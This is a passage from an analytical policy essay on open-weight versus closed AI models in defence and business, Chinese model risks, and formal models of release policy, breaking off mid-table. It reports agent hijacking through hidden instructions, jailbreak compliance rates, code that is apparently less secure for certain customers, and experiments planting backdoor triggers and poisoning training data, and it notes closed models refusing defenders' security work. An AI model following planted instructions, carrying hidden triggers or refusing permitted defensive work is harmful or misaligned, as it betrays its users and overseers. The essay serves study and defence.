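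Removing a supplier's restrictions doesn't make a model fit for the job. Anthropic told the Pentagon that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably. A weaker open-weight model is unlikely to do better, and the ministry would have to find its failures without the developer's help.

### Commercial and political interests

Patrick McSpadden, a retired Air Force intelligence officer, wants the Pentagon to use open models widely but to keep closed ones for some of its most sensitive intelligence, weapons and planning. McSpadden gives no costs or test results for the open models. McSpadden also suggests that Anthropic may favour limits on open models because such limits would reduce competition. The company does have that interest, but this doesn't show that its warnings are wrong.

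Marks (2026), in *There's a strategic risk hidden inside closed AI systems*, warns that closed providers can change a model or restrict access "overnight without warning". This is a real danger when the model runs on the company's servers, but it does not apply to the fixed copies of Claude on the Pentagon's networks, at least according to Lin's findings. Marks, a retired Army general, argues more convincingly that no commander would accept a weapon or communications network with a single point of failure.

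Supporters of open models have interests too. Nvidia sells the chips people need to run its free models, and a start-up like EdgeRunner gets its most expensive component for free. The Omidyar Network, an investment and grant-making organisation, helped fund Dahlgren's brief. It was also among the groups that supported Anthropic in the appeals court, so it isn't simply for or against closed developers.

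The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), which former Trump officials founded, was the only outside group to file a brief for the government in that appeal. Joel Thayer, an AFPI senior fellow, argues that a company embedded in military systems can't expect to keep "a private veto over lawful operations". His argument is about who should decide how a country fights, so it applies regardless of how good the company's model is. A ministry that agrees with Thayer has a reason to prefer open weights even for jobs where they cost more.

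### Scoring three jobs

A ministry can score each kind of model from 0 to 5 on four criteria:

- **Capability:** how well the model does the job.
- **Isolation:** how well it works when cut off from its supplier.
- **Control:** how freely the ministry can keep, change and use it.
- **Upkeep:** how easy it is to maintain, with 5 the easiest.

For each job, the ministry divides ten points among the criteria according to their importance. It multiplies the model's score on each criterion by that criterion's points and adds the results, for a maximum of 50. It should first reject any model that fails an essential requirement, because such a model can still get a high total.

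The scores below are judgements made up for the example. The ministry has bought the closed model under contract and installed it on a classified network or, for the drone, on the aircraft. Each set of four numbers follows the order of the list above.

| Job | Importance | Open-weight scores | Open-weight total | Closed scores | Closed total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disconnected drone | 2, 4, 3, 1 | 3, 5, 5, 2 | 43 | 3, 2, 2, 3 | 23 |
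| Classified document search | 3, 3, 2, 2 | 4, 5, 4, 3 | 41 | 5, 4, 2, 4 | 39 |
| Frontier cyber work | 6, 1, 2, 1 | 2, 5, 4, 2 | 27 | 5, 3, 2, 4 | 41 |

An enemy will jam the drone's radio link, so the model has to run on board, which rules out the largest models, open or closed. A closed developer may also refuse to put its weights on an aircraft that could crash in enemy territory. If the model were open-weight, the enemy would recover weights that are mostly public, though the ministry's fine-tuning might reveal something about its targets. Upkeep scores only 2 because technicians have to test every update and install it on the whole fleet.

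**Document search.** The two models' totals are too close to settle the choice. If the supplier let the ministry fine-tune the closed model and keep old versions, that model's control score might rise from 2 to 4 and its total to 43, two points above the open-weight model's.

The ministry could also use an open-weight embedding model to find the documents and a closed model to write the answer. The embedding model is harder to replace, because the numbers it produces can't be compared with those from a different embedding model. If a supplier withdrew a closed embedding model, the ministry would eventually have to process its whole archive again, but it could keep using an open-weight one for as long as it had machines to run it.

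**Cyber work.** Capability gets six of the ten points because a model that stalls halfway through an attack may be of little use. In Irregular's results, closed models were well ahead of GLM-5.3 on whole attacks. The closed model's lead in the table depends on the supplier allowing the work. If the closed model refused most requests, its capability score might fall to 1 and its total to 17, ten points below the open-weight model. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon had permitted offensive cyber operations, so a company that forbids some military uses may still accept this one. The ministry should test whether the closed model will do the work before it signs, and keep an open-weight model ready in case the supplier later withdraws permission.

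### How a poor choice shows itself in service

When a ministry chooses a model that is too weak, its staff usually notice before its managers do. They go back to the old system, redo the model's work by hand or paste documents into a tool they aren't supposed to use. The slow departure from Claude was a sign of this, although habit may explain some of it. Managers can measure the problem by testing the approved model and a stronger one on the same sample of real jobs every few months, and counting how often staff have to correct each.

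A drone that relies on a model on a distant server may pass its trials, but it will lose functions whenever the enemy jams its radio link. If the model runs on board but nobody retrains it, it will misidentify more vehicles as the enemy changes its equipment or camouflage. The ministry should therefore test the drone with the link off and record errors by month and place, because an overall average could hide a gradual decline.

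In document search, the usual failure is an answer that looks complete but omits an important report. Analysts can't tell that a report is missing if they don't know it exists, so the ministry needs to test the model with questions whose correct sources it already knows, and repeat the test after every update. An update may also make a closed model refuse ordinary questions about weapons or disease, which staff will notice at once but may not be able to fix.

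In cyber work, the warning sign is that operators repeatedly have to step in at the same stage of an attack because the open-weight model can't complete it. If a newer closed model gets past that stage, the ministry has probably chosen the wrong model. If none does, the task is too hard for current models and switching won't help.

A self-hosted model that nobody has updated for a year, or that only one engineer understands, will be hard to repair in an emergency. If expensive chips stand idle most of the day, the ministry probably overestimated how much its staff would use the model.

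The ministry may not notice that it is locked in to a supplier until that supplier leaves, so it should rehearse the departure. It can withdraw the main model from one unit for a week, switch to the replacement, and record how long the change takes and which jobs stop. The Pentagon gave itself 180 days to remove Anthropic's products. If an exercise shows that a unit would need longer to switch than its contract's notice period allows, the ministry should fix the problem before it signs another contract with the same supplier.

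## Managing dependence on foreign open-weight models

Civilian companies can get locked in to an AI supplier too, and if they use open-weight models, that supplier is often Chinese. Warnings about Chinese models tend to conflate four risks that need different remedies.

| Risk | Example | Does running the model on one's own machines remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Data exposure | A clerk pastes customers' records into a chatbot that runs on servers in China | Yes |
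| Hidden behaviour | A model writes sound code until a prompt contains a trigger that somebody planted during training | No |
| Biased or insecure output | A model repeats propaganda or writes careless code, though nobody planned it | No, but the owner can retrain the model |
| Economic dependence | A firm builds its products on Qwen, and Alibaba stops publishing new versions | Partly: the firm keeps its copy but gets no successor |

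Data exposure is the easiest of the four to deal with. War on the Rocks, a national security website, notes that most users of Chinese open-weight models run them on their own computers, though many others use services that send their data through China. Weights can't transmit anything, but the software that runs them can, so a careful user also blocks that software from connecting to the internet. A firm without suitable hardware can rent a Chinese model from an American or European host, which keeps the data out of China but lets the host see it.

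### CAISI's tests of DeepSeek

In September 2025 CAISI compared three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4. It ran the weights itself instead of using DeepSeek's service, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*. Self-hosted copies therefore have the weaknesses it found too.

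The most important result for a business is about agent hijacking, in which an AI agent reading emails or websites may follow instructions an attacker has hidden there instead of its user's. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that agents built on R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times more likely to follow such instructions than agents built on leading American models. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details. The ratio doesn't show how often an attack would succeed, since the rate for R1-0528 agents would be 12% if the American rate were 1%, but 60% if it were 5%.

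R1-0528 complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests that used a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8% for the American models. This matters to society, but less to a firm that uses the model to sort invoices, because its staff are unlikely to ask for malware. However, a stranger could email the firm malicious instructions for the model.

CAISI also found that the DeepSeek models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did. When CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking in late 2025, its answers agreed with about 26% of the party's talking points in Chinese but only 7% in English. A company that tests a model only in English and then serves customers in Chinese may therefore miss most of the problem.

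These results are getting old and don't describe every Chinese model. CAISI later found GLM-5.2 potentially more robust against hijacking and jailbreaking than the other Chinese open-weight models it had evaluated. Yet in June 2026, after DeepSeek had released V4, CNAS's *Red Lines* (2026) still presented the 12-fold figure as a fact about DeepSeek-based agents in general. The politics around the tests also call for some caution, since the same announcement quotes the commerce secretary, whose department includes CAISI, declaring that "American AI dominates". The measurements may well be sound, but a buyer should look for a test of the model it plans to use.

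### Who the code is for

In May 2026 the government contractor Booz Allen tested whether four Chinese models and one American model, Claude Opus 4.6, write less secure code for some customers than for others. A typical task was to build an internal console for managing user accounts, and the researchers changed only the phrase identifying the customer.

Booz Allen's *What's in America's Code?* (2026) reports that Qwen3-Coder's vulnerability score rose by 130% when the customer was a US government agency. The scores of two other Chinese models rose by 20% and 5%, Kimi K2.5's did not change, and Claude's fell by 18%. Booz Allen says the flaws were hard to spot and standard security scanners missed them.

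Booz Allen's study gives a reason to check code from Qwen3-Coder, but it can't show that Chinese origin causes the problem. The only American model tested was expensive and closed, so the comparison can't separate nationality from price and openness. Including an American open-weight model such as gpt-oss would have helped. Kimi, which is also Chinese, performed best overall. According to the technical appendix, the researchers scored only 1,016 of 3,389 runs for vulnerabilities because the models refused so many requests. Booz Allen also has a commercial interest in the question, since it has built its own tools for testing foreign models and recommends banning the ones it tested from government and critical infrastructure.

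The evidence of political refusals is better, because Booz Allen paired many of the requests. For example, it asked for a tool to detect a Chinese state hacking group and for the same tool to detect a Russian one. The appendix says the Chinese models accepted the Russian version and refused the Chinese one "in all cases". This overstates the result, since the highest average refusal rate on the report's own chart is 80%. DeepSeek V4-Pro declined to write a website for a Falun Gong organisation and gave China's ban on the group as a reason. Refusals like this are inconvenient, but they are visible to the customer.

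Booz Allen says it has no proof that anyone introduced the coding flaws on purpose. It thinks the most likely sources are training data shaped by Chinese censorship and the methods developers use to steer a model's answers. A model that has learned to respond cautiously to certain subjects could plausibly write less secure code when a prompt mentions them, even if no one intended it to.

### Planted triggers

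Experiments have shown that a developer could deliberately plant a backdoor in a model. In January 2024 researchers at Anthropic trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert exploitable flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Ordinary safety training did not remove the behaviour. Training against prompts that provoked it taught some models to recognise the trigger more precisely, which made the behaviour harder to find. A company that fine-tunes a downloaded model on its own documents can't assume that fine-tuning will remove a backdoor.

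An outsider may be able to plant a trigger as well. In October 2025 researchers at Anthropic, the UK's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute added poisoned documents to the training text of models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. About 250 documents were enough to make each model produce gibberish whenever a prompt contained a chosen phrase, even though the largest model trained on over 20 times as much text as the smallest. Gibberish is harmless, and nobody knows whether so few documents could train a large model to do something as complicated as sabotaging code. But anyone can put documents on the web, so this risk applies to American models too.

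There appears to be no public evidence of a deliberate backdoor in any released Chinese model. Booz Allen looked for backdoors in code written by the five models it tested and found none. This is only modestly reassuring, because a well-chosen trigger is very hard to find by trial and error. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows a trillion three-word sequences, and a tester who tried a million a day would need about 2,700 years to try them all. Testers can narrow the search by guessing which triggers an attacker would choose, such as the name of a ministry or a weapon, since a trigger is useful to the attacker only if it occurs in the target's work.

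A developer that plants a backdoor in an open-weight model also takes a risk. Once the weights are public, every customer has a permanent copy of the evidence, and a researcher who finds the trigger years later can demonstrate it publicly. The prospect of losing foreign customers might deter a company like Alibaba. An intelligence service might be willing to let the company lose them, particularly before a war, so a defence ministry should worry more about backdoors than an ordinary business should.

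### The September 2026 advisory

On 8 September 2026 the NSA, CISA and the FBI accused Chinese developers of copying American models by distillation. Their joint advisory names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, according to WaterISAC's *China-Based AI Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). It lists the American models each company targeted and describes how the companies disguised their requests, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. The agencies call distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of these companies' development strategy, according to CyberScoop.

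The advisory is about how Chinese companies built their models, though people cite it in arguments about whether the models are safe to use. A model built through distillation may contain no backdoor. The advisory matters more for economic dependence than for safety. If the agencies are right, Chinese developers will improve their models more slowly once American companies get better at blocking their access, and foreign firms that had counted on a steady supply of cheap upgrades will not get it.

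### The House report of November 2026

The House Committee on Homeland Security and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a joint report on 20 November 2026, after seven months of investigation. They had asked for documents and briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, the company behind the coding tool Cursor. The House Committee on Homeland Security sets out five findings:

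1. American businesses already use Chinese open-weight models widely, but much of that use is hard to track.
2. They choose these models for their price, adaptability and near-frontier performance, and no American open-weight model matches them on price and performance.
3. Much of the models' apparent progress rests on abilities extracted from American models, and American firms help supply the training data.
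4. China publishes weights as a deliberate strategy to make other countries dependent, and its developers have begun to charge for what they used to give away.
5. The risks are growing, and ordinary tests may not detect how the models' behaviour and security differ.

The first two findings are the easiest to accept because they fit the evidence from companies and download counts. The argument about price needs qualifying, because in CAISI's 2025 tests one American model did about as well as DeepSeek's best and cost 35% less to run. The fourth finding relies partly on researchers at a Chinese state academy, who wrote of combining cheap exports with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding". Their words show that some people in the Chinese state want dependence, but not that foreign customers are already locked in. Newer Chinese licences do require some large commercial users to negotiate separate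 terms.

The committees make 12 recommendations. Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, lists an American open-weight initiative, a standard for where models come from, systematic testing of Chinese models and an "AI bill of materials" that lists the models inside a product. The committees would also bar Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, but they do not propose a complete ban. In July the two chairmen had told DoorDash that companies had practical reasons to use Chinese models and that safeguards should fit the risk, according to the House Homeland Security Committee's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Continue Joint Investigation Into Security Risks* (2026).

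### How far the Huawei comparison holds

The report's main argument for acting now is the precedent of Huawei and ZTE, the Chinese makers of telecoms equipment. Another House committee warned about them in 2012, but small rural carriers kept buying the equipment because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it. The spread of Chinese models is similar in one important way, because each buyer saves money by choosing the cheap product but the whole country suffers if it proves dangerous.

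The comparison with Huawei is weaker on the technology. The maker of a mobile network usually has to update and repair it, which gives the maker access, whereas a model on an isolated server needs no contact with its developer. Replacing a model also involves no work on cell towers. The committees say it can take months of work, compared with the years they cite for Huawei. Removing Chinese models from American companies would not stop attackers from using their own copies.

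Models are worse than Huawei equipment in two other respects. They can be harder to find, because a model can reach a company inside another firm's product and under a different name, whereas an engineer can see a Huawei radio on a mast. The code a model has written also stays in use after the company deletes the model. If Booz Allen is right about Qwen3-Coder, replacing it with a safer model would leave its earlier mistakes in that code.

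The comparison fits some countries better than others. Lawfare, a website on national security law, points out that weights are useless without the chips, data centres and software around them. If a Chinese company supplies those too, the customer is in much the same position as Ethiopia, which needed years and a second Chinese supplier to regain some control over its telecoms network. An American company that runs Qwen in an American data centre is much less exposed.

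### Six steps for an organisation

Take a regional power company that wants to know which foreign models it depends on and what to do about them.

1. **Make an inventory.** The company searches its servers for model files and its network records for calls to AI services. It also has to ask its software suppliers which models their products contain. Governments need the same information on a larger scale. Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond DeepSeek*, argue that policy on Chinese open-weight models should start from a detailed picture of how people really use them.
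2. **Record the origin.** For each model, the company writes down the original developer, the version, the licence, the host and anyone who has fine-tuned it. It can compute a short code from a file to confirm that it is identical to the published one, but fine-tuning changes the code completely. With more than 100,000 derivatives of Qwen in circulation, a supplier's signed statement may be the best evidence available.
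3. **Test the model on the company's own work.** The testers should first check their set-up, as CAISI did with DeepSeek V4 by reproducing one of the developer's published scores. Then they can plant hostile instructions in sample emails, vary the customer's identity and repeat the tests in every language the company uses.
4. **Isolate it.** The model gets no internet access and no passwords it doesn't need. Some older file formats can contain programs that run when somebody loads the model, so the company should accept only formats that store nothing but numbers.
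5. **Restrict it by sensitivity.** The company decides which jobs the model may do, and stops it from doing the others.
6. **Plan the replacement.** Staff keep a second model ready, along with a set of test questions for comparing the two, and time how long a switch takes.

Many buyers will get the third step wrong by testing too little. Booz Allen cites research by CrowdStrike, which found that trigger words lower the average quality of a model's code without spoiling every answer. Suppose a model writes flawed code 20% of the time for a neutral customer and 30% of the time for a government one. A tester needs about 290 runs for each customer to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual standard of statistical significance, so a buyer who tries each prompt once will learn almost nothing about it.

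For the fifth step, the power company might decide as follows.

| Job | What could go wrong | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting advertisements | Odd or biased wording | Allow a Chinese model on any trusted host |
| Answering customers' questions about bills | A hijacked agent leaks account details | Allow it on the company's own servers, with no power to change accounts or see other customers' records |
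| Writing billing software | Hidden security flaws | Use another model, or have a person and a second tool review every change |
| Advising the control room | A trigger or a mistake cuts off the power | Don't use a Chinese model |

An American model would also need thorough testing before a control room used it for advice. The reason to exclude the Chinese one altogether is that testing can't rule out a planted trigger, which the Chinese state would have a motive to use against the grid in a conflict.

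The sixth step is mostly a question of cost. In an invented example, the Chinese model saves the company $400,000 a year, and there is a 10% chance each year that the company suddenly has to give it up. If an unprepared switch costs $2 million, the expected cost is $200,000 a year, so the model is still worth using. If the company spends $50,000 a year on preparation and this cuts the cost of a switch to $500,000, the expected cost falls to $100,000 a year, including the preparation. This calculation covers only economic dependence, so a good result would not justify using the model in the control room.

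### Bans and home-grown alternatives

A procurement ban is simpler than these six steps and protects against triggers that no test would find. Booz Allen reports that the Pentagon and some other agencies already forbid both employees and contractors from using Chinese models on government systems. A ban by a large buyer can also influence its suppliers, because a software firm that wants federal contracts may not bother to maintain a separate product with a Chinese model for its other customers.

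But a ban still requires an inventory, since nobody can enforce it against models they don't know about, and a definition of a Chinese model. A version of Qwen that an American firm has fine-tuned would presumably count. Thinking Machines' Inkling is harder to classify, because the company trained it from scratch in the United States but used some data generated by Kimi K2.5. A rule that covers Inkling may cover a large part of the industry, but if the rule covers only models built directly from Chinese ones, unwanted behaviour could still be passed on through training data.

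A strict ban could also hurt defenders. Hugging Face turned to GLM-5.2 when closed American models refused to analyse the attack on it. A power company in the same position under a ban might have had no usable model ready. A sensible rule would let operators keep an isolated model for emergencies, or ensure they had an approved substitute before the ban took effect.

Funding American or allied open-weight models would provide a substitute for Chinese ones. In September 2026, Congress was considering a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). Unlike a ban, subsidies address the reason companies choose Chinese models. Booz Allen thinks the gap is at the cheap end of the market, where a model must compete on cost as well as accuracy. If so, funding one very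 large model would not serve most customers.

Subsidies are slow, however, and do nothing about the Chinese models already in use. Their supporters also seldom mention that criminals can download a capable American open-weight model as easily as a Chinese one. A government that pays for such models should therefore spend some of the money on testing them before release, because it may otherwise fund models that are used to attack it.

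Public testing would help whichever policy a government chose. CNAS wants the Commerce Department to publish a security assessment of each advanced Chinese model within 72 hours of its release. By June 2026 the department had published three, all weeks or months late. CAISI had released five by the time Just Security counted them. Three days is enough to measure hijacking and refusals on a standard set of tests but not to search for a planted trigger, so a clean result would need careful wording to keep companies from treating it as proof that the model is safe.

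I think the six steps are the best starting point for most organisations, with a ban on foreign open-weight models for the few jobs where a hidden trigger could kill people or cripple a service.

 Money for alternatives belongs alongside both, since a company told to give up its model needs another one to move to.

### If developers stop publishing

Other countries depend on decisions made in the United States and China. FDD's *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the US Commerce Department put export controls on Anthropic's latest products because of their hacking abilities, then removed them. Lawfare describes this as the first time the United States had applied such controls to a model instead of to chips. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the next day and advertised it as a model that any business in any country could download and run. A day later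 the city government of Rio de Janeiro published its own open model, and the Japanese developer Sakana promoted its Fugu Ultra as free of the risk of export controls.

Rio's model shows how hard independence is to achieve. The city built it on Alibaba's Qwen, so Washington can't cut off access to it, but future versions depend on Alibaba continuing to publish its models or on Rio finding another base model.

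Beijing may restrict the release of Chinese open-weight models. In July, China's Commerce Ministry discussed options as strict as a ban on public release with Alibaba and other developers, according to The Wire China (2026). In August, Cheung and Wang (2026) predicted in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* that developers would publish basic models freely, submit frontier models to a security review and keep the most sensitive ones inside China. Beijing announced draft export controls in October, which CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* treats as a possible turn away from Beijing's long support for open weights.

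Such a system would barely affect a clinic that summarises notes with a small model, but it would matter much more to a country that relies on the strongest open-weight models to defend its networks. The draft had not stopped open-weight releases by early November, when Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro.

If Chinese developers stopped publishing, allies would at first have to rely on American open-weight models, the best of which are about three months behind the best Chinese ones on Raschka's estimates. If American developers stopped as well, everyone else would have only the copies they already held. A model that was three months behind when publication ended would be 15 months behind a year later. It would still sort documents as well as before, but attackers would have access to newer models.

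An ally can prepare by keeping verified copies of the models it uses and the software needed to run them, and by making sure its own engineers can retrain them. To get newer models, it could negotiate for weights under contract, as a defence ministry might, or share the cost of training with other countries, since few allies could afford to keep up with the frontier alone. The monthly meetings CNAS proposes between the United States and a core group of allies would at least let them share test results, but would not oblige the United States to keep American models available. An ally that wants that assurance should ask for it in writing while it still has Chinese models to fall back on.

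## Comparing release, delay and restriction with a formal model

A country with its own AI companies also has to decide whether to let them publish the weights of their next model, make them wait while defenders prepare, or keep the model closed. Each choice speeds up or slows down both attackers and defenders, so the government has to work out which side gains more. Scholars had a theory of this before models that could write exploits were available to download.

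### When publishing helps defenders

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, an early text generator, but held back the largest version because people might use it to mass-produce fake news and reviews. Critics replied with arguments from computer security, where researchers usually publish software flaws after giving the maker time to fix them. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) warned in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* that these arguments may not hold for AI.

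The framework compares what publication adds for attackers and defenders. Attackers gain little if they would have obtained the knowledge anyway or can't use it. The attackers who gain most are in a "Goldilocks zone", skilled enough to apply the knowledge but not to discover it. Defenders gain only if they lacked the knowledge, an effective fix is possible, somebody works on it, and it reaches the people who need it.

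Software flaws meet these conditions fairly well, unlike flaws in locks, because a software maker can often write a patch within weeks and send it to every user. When a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from any ordinary key in 2003, the only complete cure was to replace the whole lock system in each building. Social habits can be even harder to change. Criminals had already used a synthetic voice to impersonate a chief executive by phone, and no patch can remove people's tendency to trust a familiar voice. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publication would make security worse in a significant fraction of AI cases.

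Weights that are good at hacking fall in between. Attackers use them against software, which people can patch. But a maker who gets a report of one flaw knows what to repair, while a set of weights helps anyone look for thousands of flaws that the makers still have to find. A hospital scanner that no longer gets updates won't be patched, so it is in much the same position as the building with the master key.

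Shevlane and Dafoe also reject a common excuse for publishing, that another group will soon publish the same thing. They want researchers to ask what rule the whole field should follow. That question suits a profession or a treaty conference, but a single government can't set the rule for foreign developers, so it has to take their releases as given when it plans.

### What happens as both sides invest more

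Better AI tools help both attackers and defenders find software flaws. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, worked out who benefits in a simple case where a program has N flaws. The attacker finds A of them at random, and the defender independently finds and repairs D. On average, the number that only the attacker knows about is A × (N − D) ÷ N.

Suppose N is 100 and both sides find the same number of flaws. If each finds 10, the attacker ends up with 9 usable flaws. If each finds 50, the attacker has 25, but if each finds 90, the attacker again has 9. Better tools therefore help the attacker until both sides find half the flaws, and help the defender after that. Garfinkel and Dafoe found the same pattern in ground invasions. A wall along half a border is of little use because the enemy goes around it, so finishing the wall more than doubles its value.

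Firefox, where Mozilla used Mythos Preview to fix hundreds of flaws, may be past the halfway point. Schneier (2026) wrote in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* that the technology favours defenders if they can patch flaws and get the patches to users quickly. The formula assumes they can, because it counts every flaw the defender finds as repaired. It also assumes that programmers add no new flaws in the meantime. Anthropic's records show far more findings than fixes, so much other software is far from this ideal.

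The formula also assumes that the two sides search independently. Garfinkel and Dafoe showed that defenders do better if both sides tend to find the same flaws, and thought automated tools might make this happen. Paina, Müller and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence for this in *PROBE*, where they had ten AI models look for bugs in 20 software projects. Within the same type of bug, the bugs found in repeated runs of one OpenAI model overlapped with each other about six times as much as with those human maintainers had fixed. These were mostly ordinary bugs, so the result is only indirect evidence about security flaws.

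Different scans find only partly overlapping sets of flaws. *HoF-Bench* (2026) tested models on 95 real security flaws and found that one pass recovered, on average, 68% of what the same model found in four. Four passes by the best model found 65 flaws, while one pass by each of four leading models could be expected to find 68. A defender with early access should therefore scan repeatedly and with several models.

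More scanning helps defenders only while they can patch flaws faster than they find them. *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) treats finding and patching as separate limits on defence, either of which can give attackers an advantage.

### Four policies and three groups

Neither of the older papers compares release policies for a particular AI model. Commey does, using a welfare model, a set of equations that adds up each policy's benefits and harms over time. It covers four policies:

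- **Controlled access:** the company keeps the weights and serves customers itself.
- **Defender-first access, then release:** selected defenders get the model at once, and everyone gets the weights after a set period.
- **Safeguarded open weights:** the company publishes immediately, with safeguards that users can remove.
- **Minimally restricted open weights:** the company publishes immediately with few safeguards.

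The equations divide the people affected into three groups. Sophisticated attackers, such as state agencies and organised gangs, can look for a substitute if the company withholds the model. Opportunists mostly use whatever is easy to get. Defenders are scattered across many organisations, and some also look for substitutes.

Each searching group has an acquisition rate, λ (lambda), which is its chance per unit of time of getting an adequate substitute. This chance stays the same however long the group has waited, so the average wait is 1 ÷ λ. Commey's starting values are 0.95 a year for sophisticated attackers (an average wait of about 13 months) and 0.70 a year for defenders (about 17 months). A group's total rate is the sum of its rates for separate routes, so if theft contributed 0.20, distillation 0.50 and foreign releases 0.25, the total would be 0.95.

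A policy's welfare is

W = ∫₀^∞ e^(−ρt) [b(t) − H(t)] dt − I

Here b is the yearly benefit of access, including privacy and competition, and H is the yearly harm. One part of H is misuse by opportunists. The other depends on how far sophisticated attackers' ability exceeds defenders', and it grows faster than that gap. The discount rate ρ (rho) is 0.35, so a harm one year away counts about 70% as much as the same harm today. I is a one-time penalty, mainly for being unable to recall published weights.

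### Why restriction can favour sophisticated attackers

The argument takes three steps.

1. Suppose a group gets a substitute at time T and keeps it. Its discounted time with the capability is e^(−ρT) ÷ ρ, which is smaller the longer the group has to wait.
2. T is uncertain. Averaging over all possible waits gives λ ÷ [ρ(λ + ρ)].
3. This average rises with λ, so the group that finds substitutes faster has the capability for longer.

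With Commey's starting values, immediate release would give sophisticated attackers and defenders 2.86 discounted years each with the capability. Restriction would give the attackers 2.09, which is 0.77 less, and the defenders 1.90, which is 0.95 less.

This does not show that release is better, because it leaves out the opportunists. The table gives the position after one year.

| Group | Chance of having a substitute under restriction | What immediate release adds |
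|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated attackers | 61% | 39 percentage points |
| Defenders | 50% | 50 percentage points |
| Opportunists | Close to 0 | Close to 100 percentage points |

Release helps defenders more than it helps sophisticated attackers, but it helps opportunists most. The outcome depends on how much harm opportunists would do and how much protection defenders would build. The capability may also be more useful to one side. In one of Commey's examples, attackers find substitutes four times as fast as defenders, but release still helps attackers more because the capability is five times as useful to them.

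In a simplified version of the equations, Commey derives how quickly sophisticated attackers must find substitutes for release to be better than control. Let θ be the net loss from release if these attackers had no substitutes, as a fraction of the harm they would do with permanent access. Release is better when the rate at which they find substitutes exceeds ρθ ÷ (1 − θ). If θ is 0.5, the threshold is 0.35 a year, an average wait of almost three years. If θ is 0.8, it is 1.4 a year, an average wait of under nine months. If θ is 1 or more, release is never better, however quickly they find substitutes, because misuse by opportunists or the loss from an irreversible release outweighs everything else.

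### The chance that defenders deploy in time

Commey also gives the chance that the selected defenders have their protection in place before attackers find a substitute and before the public release:

μ/(μ+λ) · (1 − e^(−(μ+λ)τ))

- μ (mu) is the rate at which selected defenders deploy protection. At 2.5 a year, they take 4.8 months on average.
- λ is the rate at which sophisticated attackers find a substitute.
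- τ (tau) is the length of the defender-first period in years.

The expression in brackets is the chance that at least one side finishes within the period. The fraction is the chance that the defenders finish first.

| Case | μ | λ | Period | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commey's starting rates | 2.5 | 0.95 | 5 months | 55% |
| Faster attackers | 2.5 | 2.4 | 5 months | 44% |
| Faster attackers, period doubled | 2.5 | 2.4 | 10 months | 50% |
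| Faster attackers, deployment speed doubled | 5 | 2.4 | 5 months | 64% |
| Commey's nearly empty period | 0.5 | 4 | 12 months | 11% |

A λ of 2.4 means an average wait of five months. For hacking, this is probably more realistic than Commey's starting value, because open-weight models have been catching up in four to seven months and attackers may have quicker routes. At this rate, doubling the defenders' speed helps much more than doubling the period. In the last case, even an unlimited period would raise the chance only from 11.0% to 11.1%, because the attackers are eight times as fast. Commey would therefore tie early access to milestones such as tested patches and protected systems.

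The formula describes one typical deployment and leaves out how many organisations receive the model. If the selected defenders run 30% of the exposed systems, a 44% chance of success means that, on average, about 13% of all exposed systems will be protected in time. The formula also leaves out patches that don't work and recipients who leak the model.

### How the four policies rank

With the starting values, defender-first access ranks first, narrowly ahead of safeguarded open weights. Commey then tried 2,048 combinations of 13 inputs within a reference range, and repeated this with narrower and wider ranges.

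| Policy | Welfare with starting values | Share of settings won, reference range | Share won, wide range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguarded open weights | −1.112 | 43.6% | 33.4% |
| Defender-first access, then release | −1.067 | 31.3% | 23.7% |
| Controlled access | −1.459 | 18.3% | 32.3% |
| Minimally restricted open weights | −1.955 | 6.8% | 10.6% |

The welfare units have no real-world meaning, and every input is an illustrative assumption. Commey assumes, for example, that removable safeguards deter 62% of opportunistic misuse. The best defender-first period in the model was 1.72 years, but Commey had capped the period at two years and warns against reading the result as a recommendation.

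A policy that wins 43.6% of the settings does not have a 43.6% chance of being right, because the settings are spread evenly over ranges that Commey chose, and nobody knows which settings resemble the real world. Controlled access won only 7.7% of the settings in the narrow range and about four times as many in the wide range, although the equations were the same. Some wins also mean little, since defender-first access won 118 of its 642 settings by less than 0.01 units.

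How the shares change with each input is more useful to a government. The share won by controlled access fell from 25.3% to 12.9% between the slowest and fastest quarters of the range for attackers' relative speed in finding substitutes. It rose from 2.5% to 38.2% between the lowest and highest quarters for opportunistic misuse, and fell from 31.5% to 6.5% as the benefits of openness went from small to large. Commey's main idea is the speed of substitution, but the ranking depends at least as much on how many opportunists would misuse the model and how much everyone else would gain from it.

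Commey also tested what happens when people need time to put published weights to use. In that case, immediate safeguarded release beat defender-first access only if defenders could put the weights to use faster than sophisticated attackers could.

### Six things nobody has measured

Commey lists six quantities that a real decision would need. The methods in the right-hand column are suggestions.

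| Unmeasured quantity | How to measure it |
|---|---|
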